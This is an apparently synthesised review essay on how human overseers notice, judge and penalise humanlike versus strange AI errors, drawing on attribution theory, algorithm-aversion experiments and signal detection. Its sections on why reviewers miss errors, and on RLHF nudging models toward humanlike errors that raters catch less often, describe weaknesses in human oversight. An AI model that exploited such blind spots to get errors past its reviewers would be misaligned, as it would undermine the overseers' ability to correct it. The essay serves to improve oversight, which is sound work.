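# How human overseers judge humanlike and strange AI errors

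## Humanlike and strange errors, and the difference between missing and forgiving them

An overseer of an AI system checks its output and gives a verdict that affects whether anyone uses, corrects or rewards that output. A radiologist who reads an AI-drafted scan report is an overseer, and so is a rater whom a developer pays to compare chatbot answers. Overseers may judge some errors by different standards than others. In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2025) illustrate their experiment with a parenting chatbot using two wrong answers to a parent who asks which brand of car seat to buy. One explains whether to install the seat in the front or the back of the car, and the other discusses which brand of baby food is best. Both are useless, but a distracted shop assistant might give the first answer, and it is hard to imagine one giving the second.

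Overseers may go easy on AI errors that look like ordinary human slips and react harshly to errors no person would make. They may also notice the two kinds at different rates, which is a separate question that needs its own evidence.

The intuition is older than chatbots. Alan Turing proposed testing whether a machine could pass for a person in conversation, and in a 1952 BBC interview, quoted in *Normality and the Turing Test* (2025), he allowed the machine to make spelling mistakes to seem "more man-like". Turing treated human error as a disguise, while the psychologist Daniel Kahneman later treated it as a standard of acceptable performance. In Adams's Observer interview, *Daniel Kahneman ‘Clearly AI is going to win’* (2021), Kahneman says that an AI's mistake looks "completely foolish to humans, or almost evil", and that driverless cars will have to be much safer than human drivers before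 people accept them. Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi (2022), in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, credit Kahneman's conference talk *A Conversation on Human and Machine Intelligence* (2021) with the idea of a "modern Turing test". In their paraphrase, a system may make mistakes that a human might make but must avoid ones that people would find absurd. That leaves open how to tell a human mistake from an absurd one, and whether people will notice either.

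### What makes an error humanlike

Writers use "humanlike" in at least three ways. One concerns which questions a machine gets wrong. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked about 100 people per task to answer 50 questions, such as whether a face in a photograph belongs to someone over 21, and measured how easy each question was by the share who answered it correctly. On this measure, a machine makes human-like errors if it errs only where most people err. If it errs only where most people succeed, the researchers call its errors "anti human-like". Dreyfuss and Raux similarly define the difficulty of a maths problem as the share of people who get it wrong.

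Sometimes writers use "humanlike" or "strange" to describe the content of the wrong answer. The two car seat replies answer the same question, so its difficulty can't distinguish them, but they differ in how close each comes to something a sensible person would say. To measure this for real chatbot failures, Dreyfuss and Raux asked parents to estimate the percentage chance that a reasonable human would misunderstand the question as the AI did. This measure doesn't work for a yes-or-no task like guessing whether someone is over 21, because such a task has only one possible wrong answer.

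Sometimes "humanlike" describes the wording around an error, and the error itself may be of any kind. *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* (2025) quotes a worker who found errors harder to detect in a system that answers like a person: "if you're not careful you just run with it".

An error can easily be humanlike in one sense and strange in another. ChatGPT once failed to count the letter "r" in "strawberry", a question almost no literate adult gets wrong, so the error is strange by item. Yet its answer, "two", is close to the correct answer, three, and a person in a hurry might well give it. Conversely, if a model answered a hard calculus problem with a soup recipe, the error would be humanlike by item, since most people would fail the problem too, but the answer itself would be strange. The baby food reply, meanwhile, could be written in the warm, faultless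 prose of a good children's nurse.

The definition of a humanlike error should not depend on fluency. An error can be humanlike because competent people also tend to make it on the same item, or because a reasonable person might give the same wrong answer. A strange error, which some writers call alien, is one that almost no competent person would make. A plausible error looks correct on a quick check, whether or not a person would have made it. An invented reference with a real journal, a sensible title and a tidy page range is both plausible and strange, since competent people seldom make up an article by accident. The strawberry count remains a mixed case, because a reasonable person might give the same answer but almost no competent person would get that item wrong. Readers therefore need to know whether researchers classified errors by item or by answer before they can interpret a finding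 about "humanlike errors".

### Missing an error and forgiving it

An overseer notices an error, judges how bad it is, infers what else the system will get wrong, and acts. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, describe a similar loop for human oversight in general, in which the overseer monitors, assesses risk, decides and intervenes. In their medical example, a radiologist detects a false positive, decides that it endangers the patient, chooses to override it and changes the report. They also separate detecting a cue from interpreting it. A bad interface or too little time can impair detection, while prior beliefs and the perceived downsides of intervening affect interpretation.

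Inference should be treated as a separate step in the sequence, because one error can lead overseers to stop giving a system work that has nothing to do with the error. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) study what they call the human generalization function: how people use what they have seen a model do to judge what else it can do. They found that when mistakes have serious consequences, more capable models can perform worse on the tasks people choose to give them, because people's generalisations do not match the models' abilities.

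The later steps can also vary independently. *Who's Sorry Now* (2025), a study of chatbot apologies, used separate survey questions to measure whether a mistake would make people angry, whether they would stop using the chatbot, and whether they would trust its next answer. Someone can be annoyed by a mistake and still keep using the chatbot, or stop using it without being annoyed. One respondent linked inference directly to action, saying they would probably quit "because I would expect it to make a mistake again".

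Overseers miss an error when they fail to notice it, which is the first step. They forgive an error at a later step, when they have noticed it but decide that it is minor, that it reveals little about the system, or that it is not worth acting on. An overseer can miss an error at first and forgive it later. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), a study of computer science students and their tutors, a student got the meaning of some code backwards, and an AI tutor accepted the description. The student realised this only when the tutor showed model answers, and then excused the tutor's mistake as expected, since "AI doesn't remember a lot, I guess". Students in the study usually explained such mistakes away, though noticing one lowered their opinion of the tutor. The study recorded only ten instances, five with human tutors and five with AI tutors, so it illustrates this sequence but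 cannot establish how common it is.

Records of approvals and rejections make it hard to tell whether an overseer missed an error or forgave it. In *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) propose separating the two more clearly with signal detection theory, a framework from psychology for decisions under uncertain evidence. It distinguishes sensitivity, which is how well a person can tell wrong outputs from right ones, from response bias, which is how readily the person reports an error given some evidence of one. If one reviewer flags 60% of wrong outputs and 10% of right ones, and another flags 80% and 24%, the two are about equally sensitive on the standard calculation, but the second needs less evidence to flag an output.

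A false approval rate, the share of wrong outputs that overseers accept as correct, cannot by itself show whether they missed the errors or noticed and forgave them. Researchers also have to include correct outputs and measure how often overseers flag them. Even then, overseers who are reluctant to report doubtful cases are not quite forgiving errors, because they may never have been sure the errors were real. In the cleanest design, researchers ask overseers to point to the error before asking what they think of the system.

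### Glaring errors and unseen ones

Many strange errors are easy to catch if the overseer looks in the right place. Anyone who reads the baby food reply will see that something has gone wrong. But *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, an IEEE Spectrum essay by Schneier and Sanders (2025), gives a reason to doubt that overseers will always look in the right place.

Schneier and Sanders begin with the checks that societies have built to fit human mistakes. Casinos rotate dealers because dealers get worse at a repeated task, and hospital staff count surgical instruments because surgical teams sometimes leave one inside a patient. Such checks work because human mistakes follow a pattern. People make more mistakes at the edge of their knowledge and when they are tired, and they will often admit when they don't know enough. The early 2025 language models that the two describe made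 mistakes that didn't cluster much by topic, and they gave right and wrong answers with the same confidence. In Schneier and Sanders's view, AI mistakes differ from human ones more in their "weirdness" than in their frequency or severity.

A reviewer who relies on the human pattern will therefore check the hard parts and skim the rest. Schneier and Sanders give the example of using a model for a business problem, where the user must be sure both that the model understands what makes a product profitable and that "it won't forget what money is". Few reviewers of a business plan would check for the second. They would easily notice the lapse if it produced an absurd sentence on the first page, but might miss it in one formula on the ninth sheet of a workbook. If the lapse survives a quick check in this way, it is a plausible error as well as a strange one.

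The essay uses examples and reports no experiment, so it is better evidence that unseen strange errors exist than of how many there are. Schneier and Sanders also concede that people share some of the behavior that seems strange in models. For example, models give different answers when a user rewords a question, and so do people in opinion polls.

### The hypothesis and what would refute it

Together, these distinctions give a four-part hypothesis. The tests in the table use planted errors, which researchers insert to measure how often reviewers find them. The errors are assumed to do equal harm. "Penalty" means the loss of trust, use, rating or reward after an overseer notices an error.

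| | Missed? | Penalised once noticed? |
|---|---|---|
| **Humanlike error** | Often. Refuted if overseers find humanlike errors at least as readily as glaring strange ones. | Lightly. Refuted if overseers cut their trust by as much as the system's true error rate warrants, or more. |
| **Strange error** | Seldom if glaring, often if nobody thinks to check. Refuted if overseers overlook glaring cases as often as humanlike ones, or if telling them where to look does not help them find the rest. | Heavily. Refuted if overseers cut their trust by no more than the system's true error rate warrants. |

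Studies need to measure whether overseers notice an error separately from how harshly they judge it once they do. Imagine that 100 overseers see a humanlike error and another 100 see a strange one. Sixty notice the humanlike error, 90 notice the strange one, and everyone who notices takes two points off the system's rating. The average loss is 1.2 points for the humanlike error and 1.8 for the strange one. This looks like leniency towards the humanlike error, but the difference arises only because fewer overseers noticed it.

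An experiment that only compares humanlike errors with strange ones can show that the kind of error matters, but not whether overseers are too lenient on one or too harsh on the other. Showing that requires a benchmark, such as the system's measured accuracy. Algorithm aversion, the tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it err even when it outperforms the human alternative, could make overseers penalize both kinds too heavily. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) found that errors on easy tasks did not reduce people's use of an AI tool significantly more than errors on hard ones, which counts against a special penalty for errors that are strange because of the task they occur on.

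It could be rational to penalize strange errors more heavily than humanlike ones. Schneier and Sanders point out that random, incomprehensible mistakes by a person often indicate a more serious problem, and that people tend to keep such a person away from important decisions. Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call judging AI by human standards a bias, since a user who knows little about a system may have no better place to start.

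### Why overseers' verdicts matter for training

Overseers' verdicts also shape later models through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In the usual version, a language model produces several answers to the same question and human raters rank them. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings. If it gives two answers the scores r(A) and r(B), a common formula puts the chance that a rater prefers A at 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))), so equal scores mean even odds and a one-point lead means about 73%. The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers score highly. Because only the raters' choices enter this process, an error that a rater missed can leave the same data as one that a rater saw and excused, even though better tools might fix the first problem and clearer instructions the second. Schneier and Sanders suggest using similar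 methods to penalise less intelligible mistakes more heavily, so that models make more humanlike ones. If the left-hand column of the table is right, that would replace glaring errors with errors that overseers are worse at finding.

RLHF also depends on raters being able to tell good work from bad. Scalable oversight methods are meant to let people supervise AI on work they cannot fully check unaided. A developer might give the overseer a second AI system, a critic, that lists possible flaws, have two systems argue opposite sides of a question, or split a long task into pieces that a person can check. These aids mainly help overseers notice errors. They could be especially useful for strange errors that people miss, because an AI critic need not share a human reviewer's assumptions about where mistakes occur, although a critic trained on human approval may have learned those assumptions.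 The overseer still has to decide which of the listed flaws matter, and can forgive a humanlike error even after the critic has pointed it out.

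## Why the kind of error might change the verdict

An overseer who notices an error will usually wonder what caused it, because the cause affects what to expect next. If a colleague writes the wrong date at the end of a long day, most people would assume she was tired, not that she can't read a calendar. Most explanations of why people judge humanlike and strange errors differently start from what people think caused them. Explanations of why people miss errors start from where reviewers look and how much evidence they need before they object. Assuming that tasks that are hard for people are also hard for AI could distort both how overseers judge errors and whether they notice them.

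### Temporary slips and permanent faults

In psychology, attribution theory deals with how people explain events. Weiner (1985), in *An Attributional Theory of Achievement Motivation and Emotion*, sorted the causes people see behind success and failure along three dimensions: whether the cause lies inside the person (locus), whether it lasts (stability), and whether anyone could change it at will (controllability). Poor aptitude for maths is internal, stable and uncontrollable. Tiredness is also internal and uncontrollable, but it is temporary.

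The stability of an error's perceived cause matters most for trust. Under Weiner's "expectancy principle", people who blame a failure on a stable cause expect it to happen again, while those who blame an unstable cause may not change their expectations at all. In one study he reviews, disappointed shoppers who blamed a bad company expected more bad products and wanted their money back, while those who blamed a bad shipment preferred to exchange the product. Weiner concedes that many of the laboratory results could be explained in other ways, but he thinks their consistency makes a strong case.

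People can easily think of temporary causes for a human slip, such as tiredness or distraction, but they find fewer for a machine. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) give the example of a driver who leaves her usual route to avoid traffic and arrives 20 minutes late. Most people would forgive this, but many would lose confidence in a GPS that made the same mistake. *How to overcome algorithm aversion* (Reich, Kaju and Maglio, 2022) found in seven studies that consumers avoid algorithmic advice partly because they assume, often wrongly, that algorithms cannot learn from mistakes. In the five studies of *Preventing algorithm aversion* (1,167 participants), people used algorithms more when the algorithms carried a "learning" label. Both results fit the stability account, since a system that learns may not repeat its error.

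This explains only why people forgive other people more readily than machines. To explain why they would treat two errors by the same machine differently, we also have to assume that overseers guess an error's cause from how it looks. The reply about installing the car seat resembles an everyday lapse of attention, so overseers may assume the cause is temporary. The baby food reply resembles no familiar lapse, so they blame the way the system works.

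If this is right, we would expect overseers to stop being lenient towards a humanlike error once they learn that the system makes it every time. That would often be justified, because a chatbot that confuses two drugs with similar names may do so whenever the names come up, however human the confusion looks. A single user can seldom check whether an error recurs. Gaube and colleagues distinguish overseers who correct individual outputs from developers who monitor a system over many tasks, and the developers are much better placed to check.

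Controllability has more to do with anger. In Weiner's model of helping, people get angry at someone who could have avoided their trouble and pity someone whose trouble nobody could control. By 2004, researchers had tested this model in 39 studies with nearly 8,000 people and mostly found support for it (Reisenzein, 2014). A language model cannot decide to try harder, so the theory suggests that people will direct their anger at the developer or whoever deployed it. An overseer could then be furious about an error and still expect the system's next answer to be fine.

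Weiner also considered globality, which is how many kinds of task a cause affects. Low intelligence, for example, affects more tasks than a poor aptitude for maths does. He did not add this dimension because no study of how ordinary people sort causes had found it. Globality may matter more for AI. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies of failures in government services, with 3,724 participants, which found that people generalise an algorithm's failure more broadly than a person's. This may be because people see AI systems as more alike than people are. If strange errors encourage such generalising, one absurd answer could count against everything a system does, and against other systems too.

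### Expecting machines to be perfect

Overseers might also react harshly because they expected no errors at all, an expectation that automation researchers call the perfect automation schema. People who hold it lose more trust after an error. *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness* describes this loss as steeper than the loss after a human error, because people don't expect a human partner to be perfect. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* offers the schema as a possible reason people often underestimate how reliable imperfect automation is.

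The schema has at least two parts, which *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* treats separately. One is a high expectation of performance, and the other is the all-or-none belief that automation either works perfectly or doesn't work. In the earlier research that the paper reviews, only the all-or-none belief predicted how much trust people lost after an error. "Shock" is therefore a slightly misleading word for the reaction, because someone can expect a system to do very well and still take an error calmly, as long as they don't think one error means the system is broken.

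On its own, the perfection account predicts a heavy penalty for every machine error, humanlike or strange. It can explain a difference between the two only if people expect perfection more on some tasks than on others, and there is some sign that they do. According to *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2020), people tend to think that algorithms are better than humans at avoiding obvious mistakes but worse at spotting exceptions to a rule. A missed exception would then fit their expectations of a machine, but an obvious mistake would not.

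Some evidence also goes against the whole idea. *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues* (Rieger, Roesler and Manzey, 2022) reports three experiments, on loans, X-rays and industrial processes, in which people trusted human support more than either AI or a conventional decision support system. *Imperfect Automation Schema* (Rieger, Manzey and colleagues) describes a pattern in which trust drops after a failure and slowly recovers in the same way for human and AI helpers, but stays lower for AI throughout. If that pattern is general, researchers who measure trust only after an error could mistake a low starting point for a harsh reaction to the error.

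Tariq, Fugelsang and Koehler (2025), in *Using conventional framing to offset bias against algorithmic errors*, suggest that people judge errors more harshly when they don't come from the customary option, which for most tasks has been a human rather than an algorithm. If so, it shouldn't matter whether an AI's error looks humanlike or strange, and people should judge AI errors less harshly as AI becomes the normal way to do a task.

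Bonezzi and colleagues (2022) point instead to an illusion of understanding other minds. People overestimate how well they understand another person's decision, but not how well they understand an algorithm's. A similar illusion could make overseers more lenient toward humanlike errors. An overseer can imagine how a system came to confuse two similar drugs, and this explanation makes the error seem limited and manageable, though it may have nothing to do with what happened inside the model. No such explanation comes to mind for the baby food reply. This could be tested by asking overseers to explain the humanlike error step by step. If the illusion causes their leniency, they should become less lenient when they find that they can't explain it.

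### A model of judging AI by human difficulty

Dreyfuss and Raux turned a related intuition into a formal model, which they call Human Projection. An overseer wants to know how good a system is at some range of tasks, such as maths problems. The overseer believes that the chance of success, p(θ, δ), depends on the system's ability θ, which is unknown, and the task's difficulty δ, which is known. The model has four parts:

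1. Success rises with ability. A more able system does at least as well on every task.
2. Success falls with difficulty. A harder task is at least as hard for every system.
3. Failures on easy tasks and successes on hard ones are the most informative. An able system almost never fails an easy task, so a failure there suggests low ability. On a hard task, even able systems fail fairly often.
4. People apply human difficulty to AI. The difficulty they perceive is λ × (human difficulty) + (1 − λ) × (AI difficulty), where λ is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly they project.

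To make the third part precise, take the more able system's failure rate and divide it by the less able system's. The smaller this ratio, the more a failure counts against high ability, so it has to be smaller on easy tasks than on hard ones. (The February 2025 version of the paper prints this inequality the other way round, but the paper's predictions need the direction given here.)

The first three parts come from the theory that test designers use to estimate pupils' ability, and they work reasonably well for people. The fourth part causes the trouble. Suppose that counting letters has a difficulty of 5 out of 100 for people and 60 for an AI. An overseer with λ = 0.8 would estimate the difficulty for the AI at 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 60 = 16, and would be very surprised when it failed. Dreyfuss and Raux derive the formula by assuming that the overseer has only a rough idea of what the AI finds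 hard, and so relies on what people find hard. Overseers who know a system well should therefore project less.

Two predictions follow. Before seeing any results, people will expect an AI to do worse on tasks that people find hard. After seeing a result, they will lower their expectations more for a failure on an easy task than on a hard one, and raise them more for a success on a hard task than on an easy one. Dreyfuss and Raux extend the idea to the content of answers by replacing difficulty with reasonableness, meaning how similar an answer seems to a useful one. The model thus covers errors that are strange because of the task or because of the answer. Their experiments with maths problems and the parenting chatbot supported both versions of the model.

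Dreyfuss and Raux also show that, in the model, a firm that projects cannot settle on using AI for only its easy tasks or only its hard ones, even when that would earn the most money. If the firm finds that an AI beats its staff at the hard tasks, it will conclude that the AI has more ability and so must be better at the easy tasks too.

### A worked example

Suppose a system is equally likely to be good or poor, and an overseer sees it fail one item. By Bayes' rule, the chance that it is good is then g / (g + b), where g is how often a good system fails that kind of item and b is how often a poor one does. The table shows this chance for an overseer who judges the system as if it were a person, and for one who knows that its failures are unrelated to how hard an item is for people.

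| Item failed | Good system fails | Poor system fails | Chance that the system is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, judged as a person would be | 1% | 20% | 5% |
| Hard, judged as a person would be | 19% | 60% | 24% |
| Either, if human difficulty is irrelevant | 10% | 40% | 20% |

If half the items are easy and half hard, good systems fail 10% of the time overall and poor ones 40%. The overseer who projects gets these rates right and is wrong only about which items the systems fail on. That still makes the penalty for the strange error much too heavy (5% instead of 20%) and the penalty for the humanlike one slightly too light (24% instead of 20%). Other numbers would change how far off each penalty is.

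More evidence may not help. Suppose the system is good, and the overseer tries it on 100 easy items. It fails ten, as a good system with this pattern would. An overseer who knows that difficulty is irrelevant is now almost certain that the system is good, but one who projects is almost certain that it is poor, because ten failures in 100 are tens of thousands of times more likely at a 20% failure rate than at 1%. Including hard items would correct the second overseer's mistake, since the system would do surprisingly well on them. But an overseer who has seen the system fail ten easy items may not test it on hard ones.

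### When a harsh reaction is right

The projecting overseer in the table is wrong only because this system's failures don't follow what humans find difficult. If they did, 5% would be correct, and anyone who stayed at 20% after an easy failure would be too lenient.

A strange error can also be a sign of a serious hidden fault, such as corrupted training data. Suppose that 2% of systems have such a fault, and that faulty systems give an absurd answer to one question in ten, while sound ones do so for one in a thousand. A single absurd answer then raises the chance of a hidden fault from 2% to about 67%. If humanlike errors are equally common in both kinds of system, seeing one leaves the chance at 2%. In this case the overseer should take the system out of use after one absurd answer until someone has checked it, even if its average accuracy is high.

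The kind of error can also affect how much damage it does. Hospitals expect people to confuse similar drug names and can check for that, but they may have no check for a system that enters the patient's room number as the dose. If strange errors are more likely to get past existing safeguards, they should carry a larger penalty than their frequency suggests. But strange errors can also do less damage on average if overseers catch more of them. Suppose an absurd error would do ten times as much damage as a humanlike one, but overseers catch 99% of absurd errors and only half of the humanlike ones. The expected damage per error is then 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 for the absurd kind and 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for the humanlike kind, which is five times as much.

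A fault in a model affects everyone who uses that model, while a tired clerk's slip affects only the work at one desk. Because copies of a model share its faults, it is reasonable to generalise from one copy to the others. Generalising to another company's model needs more justification, because that model may not have the same fault.

A large penalty may also be right for some tasks and wrong for others. An overseer who sees a model miscount letters has good reason to stop using it to count letters, but much less reason to stop using it for calculus help. To show that a harsh reaction is a bias, researchers must therefore find out how a system's strange errors relate to its other errors and how much harm the strange errors cause.

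### Why overseers miss errors

All of this applies only to errors that someone has noticed. In their review of research on how people deal with faulty automation, McBride, Rogers and Fisk divide error management into detecting an error, understanding it and correcting it. They relate success at each to features of the automation, the person and the task, and to variables that emerge when people work with automation.

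Attribution belongs to the middle stage, but it can affect the other two. An overseer who finds a wrong exchange rate in a spreadsheet will probably correct just that cell if they think it was a slip. If they think a fault in the system caused it, they will naturally search the other sheets for the same mistake. Leniency towards humanlike errors could therefore cause overseers to miss errors later.

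Whether people notice an error depends heavily on what they expect. According to the National Academies' *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), air traffic controllers are weak at detecting unexpected, infrequent events, and their expectations shape what they perceive. The report treats both weaknesses as typical of skilled operators elsewhere. Supervising a machine can make this worse. *Brain mechanisms of automated conflict avoidance simulator supervision* explains that people who monitor a task rather than do it often become less able to notice when the system goes wrong, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem.

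Signal detection theory makes it possible to say whether expectation changes a reviewer's sensitivity or response bias. Researchers express response bias as a threshold, or criterion, for how much evidence the reviewer needs before flagging an output. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formulas for people who check AI-assisted work. If H is the share of errors that a reviewer flags and F is the share of correct statements flagged by mistake, then

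sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. The earlier reviewer who flagged 60% of wrong outputs and 10% of right ones has a sensitivity of about 1.5 and a criterion of 0.5. The one who flagged 80% and 24% has almost the same sensitivity but a criterion of about −0.1.

The best threshold depends on how common errors are and on what mistakes cost:

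best threshold = (share right ÷ share wrong) × (value of passing a right output + cost of a false alarm) ÷ (value of catching an error + cost of a miss)

A threshold of 9 means the evidence must be nine times as likely if the output is wrong as if it is right. The threshold should be higher when errors are rarer and lower when missing an error does more harm.

Dreyfuss and Raux's model assumes that people project human difficulty onto AI, and the same assumption can be applied to misses. Suppose a reviewer believes that a system is good and expects it to fail as a person would, on 1% of easy items and 19% of hard ones. If the costs and values balance out, the reviewer's threshold for flagging an error will be 99 on easy items and about 4 on hard ones. If the system really fails on 10% of both, the best threshold is 9 for both. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, a reviewer with a sensitivity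 of 2 then catches about 10% of the errors on easy items and 61% of those on hard items, when the best threshold would catch 46% of each. So a reviewer who projects human difficulty onto AI could miss most strange errors, the ones on easy items, and still overreact to the few that get noticed.

Glaring errors are an exception because reviewers are more sensitive to them. With a sensitivity of 4, the same reviewer would catch about 80% of errors on easy items, even with the threshold at 99. Among strange errors, reviewers are therefore most likely to miss the plausible ones.

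People are more reluctant to report things that are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched images for a target. When the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%, the miss rate rose from 7% to 30%. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) review many such experiments in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*. They attribute the change mainly to people needing more evidence before they report a target, with little loss in their ability to tell whether one is present. Radiologists and airport security officers show a similar pattern to novices. This suggests that as an AI system gets more accurate, its overseers may miss a larger share of the errors that remain.

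People in these experiments look for objects in pictures, which is a different task from checking a legal memo. Feedback also matters. Searchers who are told after each trial whether they were right learn from a long run of correct "nothing there" answers that targets are rare. Caruso and colleagues cite several experiments in which the effect disappeared without feedback, and some classification tasks in which it reversed. Many overseers of AI never find out what they missed, so it is hard to say how strongly the effect applies to them.

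Searchers also have what Caruso and colleagues call a quitting threshold, the time they spend looking before deciding there is nothing to find. This threshold may matter as much for long AI outputs. A reviewer who has checked the difficult parts of a report and found them sound may stop before reaching a simple sum that is wrong.

Fluent writing could also lower suspicion, but there is little direct evidence for this, and in theory it could raise suspicion instead. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), which is about language models overseeing other models, sets out two competing hypotheses about long, rigorous-looking records of steps. Such a record may make errors harder to tell from sound work, which would lower sensitivity, or it may give the overseer more claims to doubt, which would lower the threshold for flagging errors and lead to more false alarms on correct work. Human reviewers could respond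 either way.

Large errors don't always stand out. MITRE's *Lessons Lost* reviews early experiments on control systems in which people quickly noticed failures that caused big, visible deviations. But in *Putting a human in the loop*, where people could adjust an algorithm's estimates of how well others had performed, they adjusted 64% of the estimates with small errors and 60% of those with large ones (at least 26 percentile points from the truth). When they did adjust an estimate, they made smaller changes to the ones that were further off. Participants could not see the true score, so a very wrong estimate could look as reasonable as one that was nearly right.

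## Experiments where a person and a machine make the same mistake

To test whether people hold machines to a different standard, researchers can describe the same mistake to two groups, changing only whether a person or a machine made it. If the groups react differently, the source of the mistake must be the reason. Most of these experiments use forecasts, screening decisions or car crashes, and few involve chatbots. Their results look contradictory at first, partly because some researchers asked whether people would keep using the machine and others asked whom people blamed.

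### Betting on a forecaster after seeing it err

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five studies with 2,367 people in all. In the first, 361 people at a university laboratory acted as business school admissions officers. They used facts such as test scores and work experience to forecast how well real past students had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model built on the same kind of data made forecasts too.

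The researchers randomly divided participants into four groups. One group saw the model's forecasts for 15 students and learned the true result after each. Another made its own forecasts and learned the results. A third group did both, and the fourth skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether to be paid based on the model's forecasts or their own for ten more students. Each forecast within five percentile points of the truth earned them a dollar.

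The second study assigned all 206 participants to the version with both forecasters and varied how they earned their bonus. Two more studies, with 410 and 1,036 people recruited online, used a task about US states instead of students, in which participants ranked the states by number of departing airline passengers. In the last study, 354 people chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's.

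The model was more accurate than people in every study. People's forecasts contained 15–29% more error than the model's when they were about students, and 90–97% more when they were about airline passengers. Yet in all four studies that varied what people had seen, those who had watched the model were less likely to bet on it. Judging from the paper's test statistics, watching both forecasters cut the share choosing the model by roughly 40 percentage points in the first study, 24 when the alternative was a stranger, and 13 to 16 in the airline studies, compared with people who had not seen the model perform. Across the five studies, 83% of those who watched both had seen the model outperform the person. Watching a person err did not significantly reduce the share who chose the person.

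In the first study, people overestimated the model even after seeing it err, which makes it harder to say that they judged it too harshly. Those who had seen no forecasts guessed that the model would come within five points 47% of the time, and those who had watched only the model guessed 28%. The true rate was about 18%, so seeing the model err had made people's estimates more accurate. Participants who had watched only their own forecasts overestimated themselves even more, guessing that they came within five points 27% of the time when the true rate was about 14%.

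People's choices also didn't always match their estimates. In the first study, those who had watched both forecasters thought the model would come close more often than they would (37% against 32%), but most still bet on themselves. Across the five studies, most people who were equally confident in the model and the person chose the person, particularly if they had seen the model perform. A survey of trust could therefore understate the effect of an error on people's choices, because an overseer may rate a system as highly as a colleague and still give the next job to the colleague.

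### One bad piece of advice

In Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments people had to accept or reject the model outright, and its errors were not the same as theirs. Researchers who study advice can make the error identical and measure smaller changes in how much people rely on the adviser. They ask for a first estimate, offer advice, and then ask for a final estimate. The weight of advice is

(final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

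Someone who guesses that an operation will take 60 minutes, is advised that it will take 90, and settles on 75 has given the advice a weight of 0.5.

*Understanding Algorithm Aversion* (Prahl and Van Swol, 2017) reports a similar experiment with surgery times. As *To Err Is Human, Not Algorithmic* (Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova, 2021) describes it, participants made 14 forecasts with advice from either a person or a computer. The advice was good until the sixth forecast, when everyone received the same bad advice. After that, people with a computer adviser reduced their use of its advice more than people with a human one.

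Prahl and Van Swol did not find that people generally used human advice more than automated advice. A difference appeared only after the bad advice. This makes the result more convincing, because if people had started with a low opinion of computers, the difference would have been there throughout.

Prahl (2018), in *Mortal Versus Machine*, followed this with two more studies and again found that people judged automated advisers more harshly after bad advice. The reaction was stronger when the automated adviser had replaced a human one. This suggests that in workplaces that have just handed a task to an AI system, some overseers' harshness may reflect the change as much as the error. People can also dislike a source of advice and still take the advice, as the title of one of the studies, "Utilized but Despised", indicates.

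### Less blame and less forgiveness

Renier and colleagues ran their own experiment, which measured a wider range of reactions. They recruited 880 people online and analysed the answers of the 709 who passed checks on whether they had read the material properly. Participants read about John, whose application for a job or a mortgage was mistakenly rejected. The scenario varied whether a person or an algorithm made the mistake and how badly it affected John. The table gives the average reactions on a scale from 1 to 5.

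| Reaction | Person erred | Algorithm erred |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting the error | 2.81 | 2.59 |
| Negative feelings | 3.04 | 3.21 |
| Blame | 3.81 | 3.38 |
| Holding the decision maker accountable | 3.85 | 3.23 |
| Forgiveness | 2.75 | 2.47 |
| Wanting to train the person or improve the algorithm | 4.17 | 4.64 |
| Wanting to fire the person or stop using the algorithm | 2.44 | 3.38 |

People blamed the algorithm less and also forgave it less, possibly because many of them felt that an algorithm was not the kind of thing one forgives. Forgiving usually means giving up a grievance against someone responsible, so a low forgiveness score for a machine is weak evidence that people resent it.

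The largest difference is in the last row, where participants were much more willing to stop using the algorithm than to fire the person. This row is the closest to what an overseer does, but the two actions are hardly equivalent. Firing someone takes away their income, and people may hesitate to do that for reasons unrelated to how bad they think the mistake was. Participants were about equally willing to keep using the company whether the person or the algorithm had made the mistake.

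The gap between reactions to the person and to the algorithm was almost the same however badly the rejection hurt John. Participants who read that such algorithms perform as well as people at the task accepted the error as much as those who read that the algorithms perform better, and the two groups felt equally negative about it. If harsh reactions came from expecting machines to be perfect, the second group should have been more disappointed.

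### When the overseer misses the machine's error

In *Drivers Are Blamed More than Their Automated Cars When Both Make Mistakes*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) asked people about hypothetical crashes that killed a pedestrian. Each car had a main driver and a second driver whose job was to step in if the first made a mistake. Either driver could be a human or a machine. When the machine was the main driver and the human was the second, the human was an overseer in the ordinary sense.

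In some crashes, the main driver was on a safe course and the second driver wrongly swerved into the pedestrian. Participants blamed the second driver far more than the main driver, and whether the second driver was a human or a machine made little difference. In other crashes, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second driver failed to intervene, so both were at fault. In each of the first two studies, participants rated the human in these crashes about 17 points higher than the machine on 100-point scales of blame and causal responsibility.

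Most of this came from leniency towards machines that had a human partner. The machine did the same thing in each case, but the average rating was 68 when both drivers were machines, 57 when the machine drove with a human on standby, and 53 when the machine was on standby while a human drove.

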